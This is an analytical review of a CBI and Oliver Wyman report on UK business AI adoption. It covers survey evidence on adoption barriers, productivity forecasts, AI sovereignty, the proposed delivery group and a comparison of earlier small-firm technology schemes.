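If the obstacle is execution, well-run firms should do better with AI. *More than Just Plug & Play*, a September 2026 conference presentation by Diane Coyle, Nghi Nguyen, John Lourenze Poquiz and Rebecca Riley, tests part of that idea with an official survey of British management.

The survey contains 23 questions about how a firm solves problems, tracks performance, sets targets, and promotes and trains staff. The answers produce a management score between 0 and 1. Coyle and colleagues matched firms' 2020 scores with their use of AI in 2023. They compared firms that used AI in their processes with firms that thought AI applicable to them but had not tried it. The comparison allowed for size, industry, age, region, productivity, foreign ownership and family management.

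Firms with better management in 2020 were more likely to be using AI three years later. Among otherwise similar firms, those with a management score 0.1 higher were about 2.5 to 2.8 percentage points more likely to use it. The link was stronger for AI than for cloud computing, robotics, or specialised software and equipment. Firms that were good at setting targets and firms that let local managers make decisions about new products were especially likely to use AI.

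Measuring management first makes it less likely that AI improved the scores. But the survey did not ask about AI until 2023, so some firms may already have been using it in 2020. An ambitious owner or a well-educated workforce could also lead to both better management and earlier adoption, in which case teaching a firm to set targets might do nothing for its use of AI. AI was also much less common when the data were collected. Only 8.6% of the 7,525 firms in the sample used it in their processes, and half said it did not apply to their business.

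Another 9.2% of the sample had tested AI without going on to use it. These firms are the most relevant to the execution divide, but Coyle and colleagues excluded them from their main measure. The study therefore helps to explain which firms start using AI. It does not establish why some do not get past the pilot stage, or whether good managers earn higher returns.

Firm size matters separately from management quality. ONS figures for 2025, presented by Coyle and colleagues, show AI use rising with each size band, from 24% of firms with fewer than ten employees to 44% of those with at least 250. An article from the Bennett School of Public Policy (2026), where Coyle works, concludes from the management survey that scale drives adoption more than productivity does. On this view, AI may be widening the gap between large and small firms rather than between good and bad performers, so help for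 small firms should focus on what their size prevents them from doing.

### What holds firms back

The DSIT survey covers the barriers most fully, but its summary can mislead. DSIT describes ethical concerns as the most significant barrier because 80% of the firms that named this barrier called it significant, though only 22% of firms named it. Multiplying the two percentages for each barrier gives a rough estimate of how many firms consider it significant.

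| Barrier, now or in the past | Firms naming it | Of those, share calling it significant | Share of all firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No use for AI identified | 71% | 62% | 44% |
| Limited skills or knowledge | 60% | 60% | 36% |
| Lack of tools or platforms | 48% | 64% | 31% |
| Too complex to integrate and scale | 29% | 70% | 20% |
| Unclear regulation | 28% | 72% | 20% |
| Ethical concerns | 22% | 80% | 18% |
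| Cost | 23% | 76% | 17% |

By this estimate, unclear regulation seriously affects about one firm in five, while more than two in five cannot see what they would use AI for. These non-users are mostly small firms. Several firms told DSIT that staff were too busy with daily work to look into AI, and a retailer said it was hard to picture "a real application of AI in a shop". These firms wanted to see AI succeed at a business of their own size and in their own trade.

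Many small firms that use AI worry about whether they can rely on it. In the FSB's survey, 54% worried about inaccurate answers, 39% about security and 30% about legal liability. Enterprise Nation's respondents also named cost, skills and trust as concerns.

Large firms have usually found a use for AI but struggle to use it more widely. Among large firms already using AI, 43% told DSIT that cost was holding back wider use, compared with 25% of all firms using AI. They were also more likely to cite unclear regulation (39% against 26%) and complicated data (39% against 23%). Connecting AI to dozens of old systems is far more expensive than buying a few chatbot subscriptions, which may explain why large firms cite cost more often despite having more money.

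A lack of skills is a problem for firms of every size. It was the most common obstacle to wider use in DSIT's survey, reported by 54% of firms using AI and 64% of mid-sized ones. The ONS gets much lower figures because it asks only about the past three months. In its survey, a lack of expertise had delayed adoption at about 18% of firms with 100 to 249 employees, and 41% of firms with ten or more employees reported no barriers. Training is the usual response, but only 11% of firms with ten or more employees had given AI training to over half their workforce.

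### Two divides

British data support the existence of an execution divide, since many firms use AI but few use it extensively. They also show a larger divide between users and non-users, with about two-thirds of British firms still not using AI. The CEO survey could hardly detect this larger divide because almost all its companies were at least trying AI. The CBI's definition of the execution divide leaves out non-users, although its proposals for local support are partly meant to reach them.

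Large firms are much more likely than small ones to use AI. Among firms that use it, however, 17% of those with fewer than ten employees report using it extensively, compared with 9% of those with 250 or more. Combining these shares with the ONS's adoption figures gives similar rates of extensive use across all firms in each group, about 4.8% for the smallest and 4.4% for the largest.

The figures warrant caution because the questions are new and large firms were much more likely to answer that they did not know. "Extensive" use also means something different in a four-person design studio, where everyone may use the same image generator, than in an insurer that has rebuilt its claims department. Even so, the figures suggest that small firms are not simply laggards, and a small firm that has found a use for AI has fewer departments to persuade.

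The help worth paying for differs between firms that have piloted AI and firms that have never used it. A manufacturer with a successful pilot may need better data and someone with the authority to change its processes. A builder who has never used AI needs a convincing example first, and may reasonably decide to wait. A national target that treats all non-use as failure would encourage firms to buy tools they don't need. But most of the firms DSIT interviewed at length that had no plans to use AI thought it would become inevitable in their industry, so many of them are probably postponing a decision.

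### Five layers for measuring adoption

A single percentage cannot show both divides. The CBI and Oliver Wyman propose that the AI Economics Institute measure adoption in five layers, using surveys, spending data, company accounts and AI suppliers' records of how customers use their tools. The results could also go into the scorecard they want for the delivery group.

The table applies the layers to an imaginary engineering firm in the Midlands with 40 employees, which makes parts for pumps.

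| Layer | What it covers | The imaginary firm |
|---|---|---|
| Incidence | Whether the firm uses AI, and in which jobs and departments | Yes in sales and quality control, no elsewhere |
| Maturity and intensity | Pilots and live use, frequency, budget, importance to the main business | All four sales staff use AI daily to draft quotations. A camera that spots faulty parts is on trial on one of four production lines. The two cost £9,000 a year. |
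| Organisational enablers | Data, skills, management, finance and outside help | Managers review waste every week, but the firm's drawings sit in three unconnected systems and only one engineer has had AI training. |
| Barriers and trust | Cost, finding a use, regulation, safety, ethics and oversight | Inspectors doubt the camera, and a major customer insists that a person check every part. |
| Outcomes | Productivity, changed processes, revenue, innovation and effects on staff | Quotations take one day instead of three. Waste on the camera's line has fallen from 4% to 3%. Sales and staff numbers have not changed. |

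The headline totals from DSIT and the ONS would count this firm as one user, the same as a firm where one person occasionally asks a free chatbot for help. The second layer shows that it has scaled one tool and is still piloting another, so it is on both sides of the execution divide. The next two suggest that the customer's rule and the inspectors' doubts are limiting the camera's use, and a bigger technology budget would remove neither. To learn whether the camera caused the fall in waste, managers would need to check the three lines without one. If waste fell there too, the cause may be a better batch of metal.

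The proposal is sensible, but some of the suggested sources do not suit their purpose. The CBI lists suppliers' records as a source on barriers, but these can show how often a customer uses a tool, not why another firm never bought one. For outcomes, it suggests administrative data and financial accounts. These would show the engineering firm's flat sales but not its faster quotations, and they could not separate the effect of AI from that of a large new order. Detailed questionnaires would fill the gaps, but they would mean more paperwork for the small firms that already say they have no time.

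Official statisticians have started some of this work. The ONS's new questions about how much firms use AI belong to the second layer, and a new dataset linking employers to their employees could help with the fifth. The ONS is working with the AI Economics Institute and aims to settle its priorities for measuring AI by March 2027.

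## Where the report expects growth to come from

The CBI and Oliver Wyman accept that it is too early to see an effect of AI on GDP, the value of everything the country produces. Any figure for what AI adds to the economy is a forecast until official statisticians can measure it. They expect growth to come from firms that use AI, which should produce more with the same staff, and from firms that supply it, which should earn money by building, installing and checking it.

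A hypothetical British insurer pays £1 million a year for an AI system to handle routine claims. The system saves £1.5 million of staff time, which is the first channel, provided the staff then do other useful work. Of the £1 million, £300,000 goes to American companies for the AI model and cloud computing. The other £700,000 goes to British firms that connect the system to the insurer's records and test it, which is the second channel. The £1.5 million and the £700,000 can't simply be added together, because the suppliers' income is a cost to the insurer.

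### What using AI could add

For the first channel, the CBI and Oliver Wyman reviewed research by academics, think tanks and official bodies. The British sources they name are the Institute for Fiscal Studies, the Alan Turing Institute and the Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces the official economic forecasts. They conclude from the research that AI could plausibly raise productivity growth by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points a year, and say that common central scenarios put GDP about 2% to 5% higher after five to ten years. They do not say which source either range came from.

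The two ranges are not quite consistent. The table compounds the extra growth and, like the CBI, treats each extra point of productivity as an extra point of GDP.

| Extra productivity growth | GDP after 5 years | GDP after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points a year | 0.5% higher | 1.0% higher |
| 0.2 points a year | 1.0% higher | 2.0% higher |
| 0.5 points a year | 2.5% higher | 5.1% higher |
| 1.0 points a year | 5.1% higher | 10.5% higher |

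At 0.1 points a year, GDP would be only 1% higher after a decade, half the lowest figure in the report's range of "2% to 5% over five to ten years". At 0.5 points, a 5% gain would take the full ten years. Gaining 5% in five years, which a reader could easily think the range allows, would need about 1 point a year, twice the CBI's maximum.

The CBI and Oliver Wyman's proposed measures of success for 2031 include a provisional target for AI to add about 0.5 percentage points to annual productivity growth, subject to checking against official data. That would more than double Britain's recent productivity growth of 0.4% a year. The target is the top of their range, and they want to reach it within five years even though they expect the benefits to take five to ten years to arrive. It is a reasonable ambition, but ministers should not base a budget on it.

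The CBI and Oliver Wyman are candid about how uncertain the estimates are. They assume no negative shocks, because they believe industry and government can manage the risks. They also list three things that the research cannot settle:

- Nobody knows what will happen to the time AI saves. An accountant who finishes a job in four hours instead of five might take on another client, do the job more carefully, charge less or go home early. Only the extra client clearly raises GDP.
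- Nobody knows how quickly firms will adopt AI, especially small ones.
- The estimates leave out knock-on effects, such as changes in wages and investment, or new firms driving out old ones.

The figures could also be too low, because they mostly cover doing existing work more efficiently. The CBI expects a significant share of long-run growth to come from new products and markets, which are harder to forecast.

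### How other estimates compare

The OBR is more cautious about the next few years. The central estimate in its *Economic and fiscal outlook* (November 2025) is that AI's contribution to productivity growth will rise to 0.2 percentage points a year by the end of the five-year forecast. The OBR expected a smaller boost than computers and the internet gave before 2008. Even after counting AI, it cut its forecast for medium-term productivity growth from 1.3% to 1.0%, partly because of weak recent figures, slower trade and an ageing population.

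Bloomberg's *AI May Help Britain's Economy, But Not Soon Enough for Labour* (2025) reports that the OBR thought AI could add as much as 0.8 points within ten years, with most of the effect in the second half of the decade. If the contribution rose in even steps to 0.2 points in year five and then to 0.8 in year ten, GDP would be about 0.6% higher after five years and 3.4% higher after ten. The ten-year figure is well within the CBI's range, but a government that had promised visible results by 2031 would have seen little of that growth by then.

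The OBR's October *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026) kept the earlier judgement about underlying efficiency. It forecasts productivity growth of 0.7% in 2027, when high energy prices hold it back, and 1.1% in 2031. If AI contributed 0.5 percentage points instead of 0.2, the 2031 figure would be about 1.4%. The OBR's *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026) assumes the same average rate over the next 50 years, with AI as one of several uncertain influences.

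Differences of this size can greatly affect government borrowing. The OBR calculates that borrowing could be £50 billion lower if productivity growth were 0.5 percentage points higher than forecast, and £40 billion higher if it were 0.5 points lower.

Economists at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, expect more from AI. In *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) estimate that it could add 0.4 to 1.3 points a year to labour productivity growth in countries such as Britain and the United States. BCG estimates 0.3 to 0.8 points for Britain. BCG says the OECD's scenarios are higher because they assume that AI will become more capable, while BCG's count only what AI can already do. The communications consultancy FGS Global cites a higher International Monetary Fund figure of up to 1.5% a year.

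Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics with Simon Johnson, is much more sceptical. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Acemoglu estimates the effect on the American economy over ten years in four steps:

1. About 20% of work, measured by its value, consists of tasks that AI could do or help with.
2. Firms will find it worth using AI for about 23% of those tasks within ten years, which comes to 4.6% of all work.
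3. AI cuts labour costs on these tasks by 27%, the average from two experiments. Labour is only part of the cost of a task, so total costs fall by about 14%.
4. Multiplying 4.6% by 14% gives a gain of about 0.66%.

The result is less than 0.07 points a year. It measures total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and equipment, so it excludes growth from extra investment. The steps also show how the 10% to 40% gains that the CBI cites for certain office tasks can translate into very little growth across a whole economy.

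Most of the disagreement is about the first two steps, the share of tasks AI can help with and the share of those tasks worth giving to it. Doubling both would quadruple Acemoglu's result to about 2.6%, comparable with the CBI's range. Acemoglu's inputs come from studies of early chatbots and similar tools, so the estimate is probably too low for the AI of late 2026. According to the UK government's adoption plan for the digital sector, the OECD found that AI could affect about 50% of tasks in IT services, and almost 80% if its capabilities expanded. But Acemoglu also expects AI to save less on harder tasks, where it is difficult to judge whether the work is right, and better models may not solve that problem entirely.

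| Estimate | Extra growth a year | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, United States | Less than 0.07 points | Firms use early AI tools for about 5% of work |
| OBR, central estimate | 0.2 points by 2030 | Adoption builds gradually |
| CBI and Oliver Wyman | 0.1 to 0.5 points | Summary of other research |
| BCG | 0.3 to 0.8 points | Only what AI can do now |
| Filippucci and colleagues | 0.4 to 1.3 points | Wider adoption and, at the top, more capable AI |

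Growth also depends on how deeply firms use AI. BCG estimates that broad use of off-the-shelf tools would add about 0.3 points a year, and that building specialised tools into the workflows of the most suitable industries would raise this to 0.8. If that is right, more than half of the possible gain depends on the kind of redesign the CBI recommends. But BCG sells advice on such projects, so the CBI's own rule against sources with a "natural bias" would probably exclude its estimate.

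Recent data do not yet settle the argument. The OBR compared growth in output per worker between late 2024 and mid-2026 with growth in the years before the pandemic. In information and communication it rose from 5.6% to 7.6% a year, and in professional, scientific and technical services from 1.1% to 3.7%. Both industries use a lot of AI. But growth also rose from 1.1% to 3.2% in hotels and restaurants, which AI has probably affected less. In finance and insurance, where the CBI expects some of the largest gains, growth fell from 2.5% to 0.3%. Figures for single industries vary a lot over such short periods, and factors other than AI are clearly affecting several of them.

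### What supplying AI could add

The second channel already brings in a lot of money, mostly for American companies. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle were on course to invest more than $700 billion in 2026, mainly in data centres and equipment in the United States. The CBI and Oliver Wyman expect more of this investment to go outside the United States, because customers want services close to home and worry about cyberattacks, conflicting rules and political tensions.

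The report offers three scenarios for Europe, each covering five to ten years, but does not estimate what AI adoption could be worth to Britain.

| Scenario | Investment in Europe | What Europe keeps | Addition to annual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $100 billion to $300 billion | Little, because it imports most hardware and profits go abroad | 0 to 0.1 points |
| Middle | $300 billion to $1 trillion | Construction, hosting, cloud and local services | 0.1 to 0.5 points |
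| High | More than $1 trillion | Chip factories and large data-centre campuses too | Over 0.5 points while building is at its peak |

If a British data centre costs £1 billion and £600 million of that pays for imported chips and machinery, building it adds at most £400 million to British GDP. The boost to growth ends when construction does. After that, the data centre contributes only what it earns from running, and some of the profit may go to owners abroad.

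The CBI and Oliver Wyman use the United States to show how much AI can add to growth. They estimate that the AI stack has added 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points to annual American growth in the last few years. The American economy grew by about 2.2% in 2025, compared with 1.3% to 1.5% in Europe, and they suggest that AI could explain 30% to 40% of the difference.

The CBI and Oliver Wyman's own figures allow a much wider range. The growth gap is 0.7 to 0.9 points. Dividing the smallest AI contribution by the largest gap gives 22%, and dividing the largest contribution by the smallest gap gives 71%. Even the middle values, 0.35 and 0.8, give 44%, which is above the stated range. The calculation also compares AI's contribution over several years with the gap in a single year, and ignores what AI investment added to European growth. The CBI and Oliver Wyman warn of "considerable error margins" in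 the estimate of AI's contribution, but they state the resulting percentage with far more precision than that estimate supports.

American growth is a poor guide to Britain's prospects because the United States is home to companies that sell AI services to most of the world. A country that hosts some of their data centres would get the building work and some jobs, but a much smaller share of the revenue.

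### Where Britain is strong

The CBI and Oliver Wyman want Britain to compete in only some parts of the AI stack. They rate Britain's position in eight areas against the other G20 countries, excluding the United States and China.

| Part of the stack | Rating | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment, or fitting AI into a firm's work | Strong | Large service industry with experience in regulated sectors |
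| AI models | Strong | Good research and start-ups, though the US and China lead at scale |
| Assurance and standards | Strong | Early start through the AI Security Institute and other public bodies |
| Data | Strong, but "latent" | Valuable health, scientific, financial and legal records |
| Computing capacity | Moderate | Public supercomputers, but dependence on foreign suppliers |
| Hosting | Mixed | Good cybersecurity, but costly and short of power |
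| Buildings, networks and energy | Mixed | Competitive networks, but patchy 5G, slow permits and expensive energy |
| Finance and insurance | Strong | World-class industries |

In a note, the authors describe the ratings as their own "qualitative indicative assessment". They publish no scores or criteria, and rate no area "weak". Leaving out the two leaders also makes the results look better. In AI models, "strong" means that Britain compares well with countries such as France, Canada and Japan, not that British firms can match the American companies whose models they buy. The data rating also describes potential, because the National Data Library, the government's project to open up public datasets, is still at an early stage.

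Oliver Wyman and Marsh do business in two of the "strong" areas, deployment and insurance. Britain is strong in finance and professional services, but the table would be more useful to a minister deciding where to spend money if an independent panel compiled it using published criteria.

The ratings reflect an argument by the CBI and Oliver Wyman that much of the value businesses want comes from applying AI to their own data and processes, not from having the most advanced model. A smaller model designed for one task is often good enough, cheaper and easier to control, and a firm may be able to run it on its own computers. On this view, Britain can do well by specialising in installing, adapting and checking AI, particularly in industries where mistakes are serious, such as healthcare and finance.

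The invented insurer would fit this description, since most of its spending goes to the British firms that make the system work. Those firms have an advantage over a software company in California because the work requires understanding British insurance law and visiting the client's offices. The claim is plausible, but the CBI does not break down revenue by layer to support it. Deployment is also labour-intensive. A consultancy needs many more consultants to serve twice as many clients, whereas a model developer can sell the same model to millions of customers.

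British firms may not keep the deployment work either. The CBI expects model developers and the largest cloud companies, which know their own products best, to compete for it. If AI systems become easier to install, the insurer might spend only £200,000 on integration instead of £700,000. That would hurt its British suppliers but help the insurer and other firms that had put off buying AI because of the cost. Since Britain has far more firms that could use AI than firms that supply it, cheaper installation would probably benefit the economy overall.

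For government, the CBI and Oliver Wyman concentrate on the things that firms cannot easily provide for themselves. They want ministers to:

- expand the AI Research Resource, the national network of public supercomputers, with published rules on who can use it and targets for how long applicants wait;
- turn the National Data Library's trial projects into a steady supply of well-documented datasets;
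- help British makers of chips, memory and cooling equipment find their first customers, including through public purchasing;
- deal with planning, grid connections and power together in AI Growth Zones, and have each zone publish a plan for benefiting local firms.

Power and planning most deserve ministers' attention because, while an insurer can choose another software supplier, no single company can fix the electricity grid. Supporting British chipmakers is a riskier use of public money, because they face much larger foreign competitors and the report does not estimate the cost or the likely return.

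### How much should Britain control?

Relying on foreign suppliers raises the issue of AI sovereignty, meaning how much control a country has over the AI it depends on. The CBI and Oliver Wyman say most businesses treat sovereignty as a matter of degree, and are happy to use global cloud services for most work but want tighter control over sensitive data. A firm might store its customers' records in Britain and keep the encryption keys itself, so that the cloud company cannot read the records. Small firms rarely think about sovereignty, because cost and skills are more pressing.

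The CBI and Oliver Wyman make an exception for critical national infrastructure, where they see reason to have some domestic capability in case Britain loses access to foreign systems. They welcome investment in British data centres but oppose any general rule forcing firms to keep their data or computing in the country. Such a rule could cut firms off from services that have no British data centre, and it would raise prices by making suppliers run separate versions for different countries.

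The CBI and Oliver Wyman say recent export controls have made the danger of losing access feel more real. They don't name a case, but an obvious one occurred two months before they published. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, withdraw its two most advanced models. Both became available again on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

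Storing data in Britain would not have protected a firm that relied on one of the withdrawn models. If the invented insurer had relied on one but still had enough staff to process claims by hand, 19 days without the system would have cost it about £78,000 in lost savings. That might not justify paying £100,000 a year to keep a second system ready. But firms that follow the CBI's advice on redesign more thoroughly have a greater need for a fallback. If the insurer had redesigned the whole department around AI and no longer had those staff, claims would have piled up for almost three weeks.

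A second American supplier would be a useful fallback if one company's service failed, but perhaps not if the US government restricted several suppliers at once. A firm can avoid that risk by downloading an open model and running it on its own machines, where nobody can withdraw it remotely. The CBI and Oliver Wyman advise firms to keep the option of using both open and closed models. But they note that China leads in large open models, and some organisations will be reluctant to depend on Chinese technology.

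Supporters of more domestic control can therefore argue that Britain needs capable models and computing of its own, even if they don't match the best American products. A model that was a year or two behind could still keep a hospital's booking system or a benefits office running during a dispute. One taskforce member called this basic supply chain resilience and asked, "why would we not also build our own capabilities?" The European Union has already gone further than Britain, with public money for supercomputers and chip factories and rules to support European cloud services. Domestic suppliers would also keep more of the revenue in the country and give ministers a stronger position in negotiations with foreign companies.

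Critics can answer that Britain would spend a great deal and still depend on other countries, because a British model would run mostly on imported chips. No British budget could match the $700 billion that five American companies planned to invest in one year. In *Rebooting the UK's Tech-Diffusion Ecosystem to Drive Growth*, a paper for the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, McBride, Subramanya and colleagues (2025) argue that only the largest economies can lead in a broad range of technologies, and that Britain should put as much effort into spreading new technology as into inventing it. Public money is also scarce, with government debt at 93% of GDP according to the OBR, and funds spent on a national model cannot go towards helping small firms use existing models.

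The June episode is a good reason to have backups, but a weaker reason to build everything at home. It lasted less than three weeks, and most firms could have managed with an older model or another supplier. For a power network or an emergency service, even a few hours without a vital system could be dangerous, so a British alternative may be worth paying for even though it would sit idle most of the time. The CBI and Oliver Wyman get this distinction roughly right, but in their discussion of sovereignty they do not list the services that need this protection or estimate its cost.

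## The proposed delivery group and national partnership

Different parts of government handle grid connections, public computing and help for small firms, and none of these measures will achieve much unless firms also change how they work. The CBI and Oliver Wyman propose a Business AI Adoption Delivery Group, a temporary partnership of government and industry, to set priorities and check that they are carried out. The CBI would convene it with other partners, and Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, would sponsor it.

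The group would feed into the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce, a unit set up at the centre of government in July. According to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*, the Taskforce directs the government's entire AI strategy and leads on AI in the public sector. Narayan runs it, and its chair, Patrick Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser, reports directly to the prime minister.

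The CBI argues that adoption by private firms needs its own group because the government has so much else to do on AI, from transforming public services to supporting British AI companies. But the Taskforce's remit already includes growth across the country, so it could do this work if ministers gave it the staff and told it to.

### What the group could decide

The delivery group would rank the report's recommendations, coordinate existing programmes, and track progress through a shared roadmap and scorecard. It would then hand the work to permanent bodies. The CBI and Oliver Wyman do not say how long the group should last, how many members it should have or who the "other partners" are, and they give the group no budget or legal powers.

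Suppose the group concluded that small manufacturers most need independent advice on choosing an AI project. It could make that its top priority, ask BIST to take responsibility for it, agree a deadline and publish whether BIST had met it. It could not fund the advisers itself, so the money would have to come from BIST or the Treasury. It also could not overrule a regulator or make a factory owner accept the advice.

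The delivery group's main power would therefore be to embarrass people. That can work on a department whose minister has signed up to a deadline, but is less likely to work on thousands of private firms that have made no such commitment. The CBI's press release nevertheless says the group would "hold government and business to account for progress".

Ministers say the Taskforce will learn from the Covid-19 Vaccine Taskforce. That body had money to spend, a short list of manufacturers to negotiate with, and a result it could count in doses. The delivery group would start with none of these, so it would need to pursue far fewer goals than the report's eleven recommendations and dozens of smaller requests.

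The CBI's position is also awkward, because it would help choose priorities from a list it wrote and help hold its own members to account. Its list of commitments at the end of the report reduces this role to taking part in the group and providing "the private sector voice". An independent chair and published minutes would make the arrangement easier to trust and cost very little.

### A scorecard with one starting figure

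The group's first task would be to agree how to judge success in 2031. The CBI and Oliver Wyman offer a draft scorecard with 11 measures, of which these are five:

| Measure | Starting point in 2026 | Provisional ambition for 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's contribution to productivity growth | No official figure | About 0.5 percentage points a year |
| Firms using AI in at least one core process, with a named owner and tracked benefits | To come from existing surveys | Fastest adoption in the G7, with smaller gaps between regions and between large and small firms |
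| Firms that innovate | 22nd in the OECD | Top three in the OECD |
| Public computing capacity and access to it | To come from capacity and access in 2025–26 | Top five in the OECD |
| AI-using firms that train staff for their particular roles | Not measured nationally | Most AI-using firms |

The ranking of 22nd is the only numerical baseline on the scorecard. The other ten measures have no baseline yet, though some have surveys or pilot projects to build on. The CBI and Oliver Wyman call the ambitions indicative and say that nobody should confirm a target until statisticians have checked the baseline.

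Even the one available figure is a poor test of AI policy. It covers innovation of every kind, and the data come from 2020 to 2022, mostly before ChatGPT was released. These were the latest data the CBI could cite from an OECD database dated April 2026. With a similar delay, the figures available in 2031 would end in about 2027, too early to reflect most of the delivery group's work.

Another difficulty is that "fastest adoption in the G7" could refer to the speed of change or to the level reached. A country that went from 10% of firms using AI to 30% would have moved faster than one that went from 50% to 60%, but it would still be far behind. Britain may already be doing well on speed, since the government's survey found that the share of firms using AI doubled in a year. In June, the UK government said that the level of use among British firms was about the same as in Germany, the Netherlands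 and Belgium.

The CBI's definition of scaled adoption makes international comparison harder still. Asking whether a project has a named owner and tracked benefits is a good way to separate serious use from casual use. But Britain could not rank itself on that measure unless the other six G7 countries asked their firms the same questions. The group would probably need two figures, a simple one for international comparison and a more demanding one for domestic use.

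Rankings also depend on other countries, so British firms could improve every year and still fall because South Korean firms improved faster. A group that is supposed to assign responsibility would get more use from measures that someone in Britain controls, such as how long a small firm waits for time on a public supercomputer. The scorecard includes waiting times for computing and data, and these deserve more attention than the rankings.

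Preparing the measurements will take time, because official statisticians are still settling their priorities for measuring AI, and the CBI's five proposed layers of measurement would need new questions and new data. If the temporary delivery group waited for a full set of baselines, it could spend much of its term working out how to measure progress.

### What already existed

By the time the CBI proposed the group, the government had appointed eight AI Champions, one for each sector in its Industrial Strategy. They are senior people from industry whose job was to write an AI adoption plan for their sector. The government published summaries of six plans on 8 June, including an interim one for clean energy.

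The plans are more specific than the CBI's recommendations. Chris Dungey, the Champion for advanced manufacturing, proposes "lighthouse factories" that use AI throughout their operations and let other manufacturers learn from them. Katie Gallagher, who covers the digital sector, is working with techUK on a library of successful AI uses. In life sciences, David Hallett wants companies and researchers to pool data so they can train and run models on it securely.

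In its interim response, the UK government welcomed the plans but stressed that they are independent advice and not formally part of its strategy. It promised to meet the Champions every quarter for the rest of their terms, track delivery, and expand the best sector pilots into programmes for the wider economy. The CBI wants its delivery group to do much the same work.

Ministers also announced support worth more than £200 million. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Government to partner with tech companies, trade unions and industry leaders* lists the main parts:

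- £100 million for BridgeAI, a scheme that matches firms with British suppliers of AI and will help them test tools in live operations;
- £53 million for new initiatives, including the expansion of Tech Town, a programme that Barnsley pioneered;
- £5 million for each AI Growth Zone, to help local firms adopt AI and train local workers.

BridgeAI, the largest item, is meant to help British AI companies find customers as well as help other firms adopt AI. These aims can conflict, because the best product for a small manufacturer may be American. If the scheme steers the manufacturer towards a British product instead, the adoption budget is partly funding industrial policy.

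Eight trade bodies had also formed a coalition, described in techUK's *UK industries unite to accelerate AI adoption*. Its members include Make UK for manufacturers, TheCityUK for finance and Energy UK, but the CBI is not listed. The coalition intends to share good practice, find solutions to common barriers, and help government deliver the Champions' plans.

### Is it one more coordinating body?

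An official who already meets the Champions every quarter, supports the Taskforce and talks to techUK's coalition could fairly ask what another group would do. Each new body needs papers, meetings and some of the minister's time. Small firms, which struggle to find the right help among existing schemes, would notice no difference. According to the UK government's summary, the manufacturing plan builds on existing programmes "rather than creating new institutions".

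The UK government's reading of the evidence also counts against a group for the whole economy. The government says support aimed at particular sectors works better than general measures, because barriers vary with a firm's industry, size and experience of technology. It adds that firms learn best from others like them, through networks they already belong to.

The CBI can reply that having so many bodies is why somebody needs to coordinate them. In January the government marked 38 of the 50 commitments in its AI Opportunities Action Plan as met. techUK's *Delivery must now be the focus* (2026) points out that the unfinished ones included those closest to daily business life, such as helping SMEs adopt AI and clearing up regulatory uncertainty. It calls for stronger coordination between the government's many initiatives. A commitment to set up an institution is easier to mark as met than one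 to change what firms do, and a group that tracked only the second kind would be useful.

The group could also help industries that the Champions don't cover. The Industrial Strategy's eight sectors leave out retail, hospitality and most of construction, where DSIT found little use of AI. The CBI has contacts in industries without a Champion, since its taskforce included Asda, the builder Kier and the delivery company Evri. This is a better argument for the group than the general one about coordination, but the CBI and Oliver Wyman hardly make it.

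Ministers could get most of the benefit without a new body. They could invite the neglected industries to the quarterly meetings with the Champions, and ask the AI Economics Institute to publish the scorecard, since the institute has no members to protect. If they prefer the CBI's version, they could reasonably require the new body to have a closing date and a list of four or five decisions to make.

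### What two earlier schemes suggest

Getting small firms to adopt technology is harder than coordinating the effort, and Britain has tried it before. Help to Grow: Digital, launched in January 2022, offered small firms a voucher for half the price of approved software, up to £5,000, for tasks such as accounting, managing customer records and selling online. The government hoped to reach 100,000 firms, but closed the scheme in February 2023 because far fewer had used it than expected.

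Made Smarter Adoption, a programme for small manufacturers, took a slower approach. It started as a pilot in north-west England, where specialists visited firms and helped them plan which technology to introduce and in what order. It also offered management training, student placements and grants that firms had to match with their own money. Ministers later extended the programme across England, and the manufacturing Champion's plan relies on it.

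The imaginary engineering firm with 40 employees shows why the second approach might work better. Its two AI systems cost £9,000 a year, so a voucher on the same terms for AI would have saved it £4,500, but would not have connected its three sets of drawings, trained its engineers or persuaded its inspectors to trust the camera. An adviser who knew other pump manufacturers might have helped with all of these, and might also have told the managers to put off the camera for another year.

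A voucher is most useful to a firm that knows what it wants but can't quite afford it. In DSIT's first survey, far more firms had found no use for AI than named cost as a barrier, and half-price software does little for an owner who can't see what it would do. The other differences between the schemes also favour Made Smarter's approach. It served one industry and began in one region, and ministers could see how it worked before they paid to expand it, which is the order the government's evidence review recommends.

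Cost still matters once a firm has found a use for AI. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) cites polling from March in which high upfront costs were among the top barriers for firms of every size. techUK had asked for financial help for small firms combined with impartial expert advice, which is roughly what Made Smarter offers.

The comparison is unfair because the two schemes had different customers. Manufacturers that volunteer for a programme are also probably keener on technology than those that do not, so their later success may owe little to the advice. Ministers kept one scheme and closed the other, which shows their preference but not either scheme's effect on productivity. Allocating places by lottery when a scheme has too many applicants would give much better evidence of its effect.

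Advice is also hard to provide to large numbers of firms. If one adviser could help 40 firms a year, reaching the 100,000 that the voucher scheme aimed for would take 2,500 advisers a full year. Britain does not have that many people who understand both AI and how to run a business such as a small bakery chain. Peer networks and worked examples cost less, which is one reason the CBI's proposals for local intermediaries and a shared library of cases look more promising than its delivery group. The group could help by insisting that new schemes compare the effects of advice, money and peer support.

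### Who belongs to the partnership?

The CBI's press release calls for a national partnership of "government, business, workers and civil society", but the report always describes the delivery group as a partnership of government and industry, with no seat for a union, charity or consumer group. The only practical plan involving all four groups is for talks on shared principles for responsible AI, which could lead to a voluntary code.

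The taskforce that drafted the proposals had a similar makeup. All 13 of its organisations came from the employers' side. They were companies, except for CPI, a centre that helps companies develop technology. The CBI also consulted civil society experts, but it names no body that represents workers.

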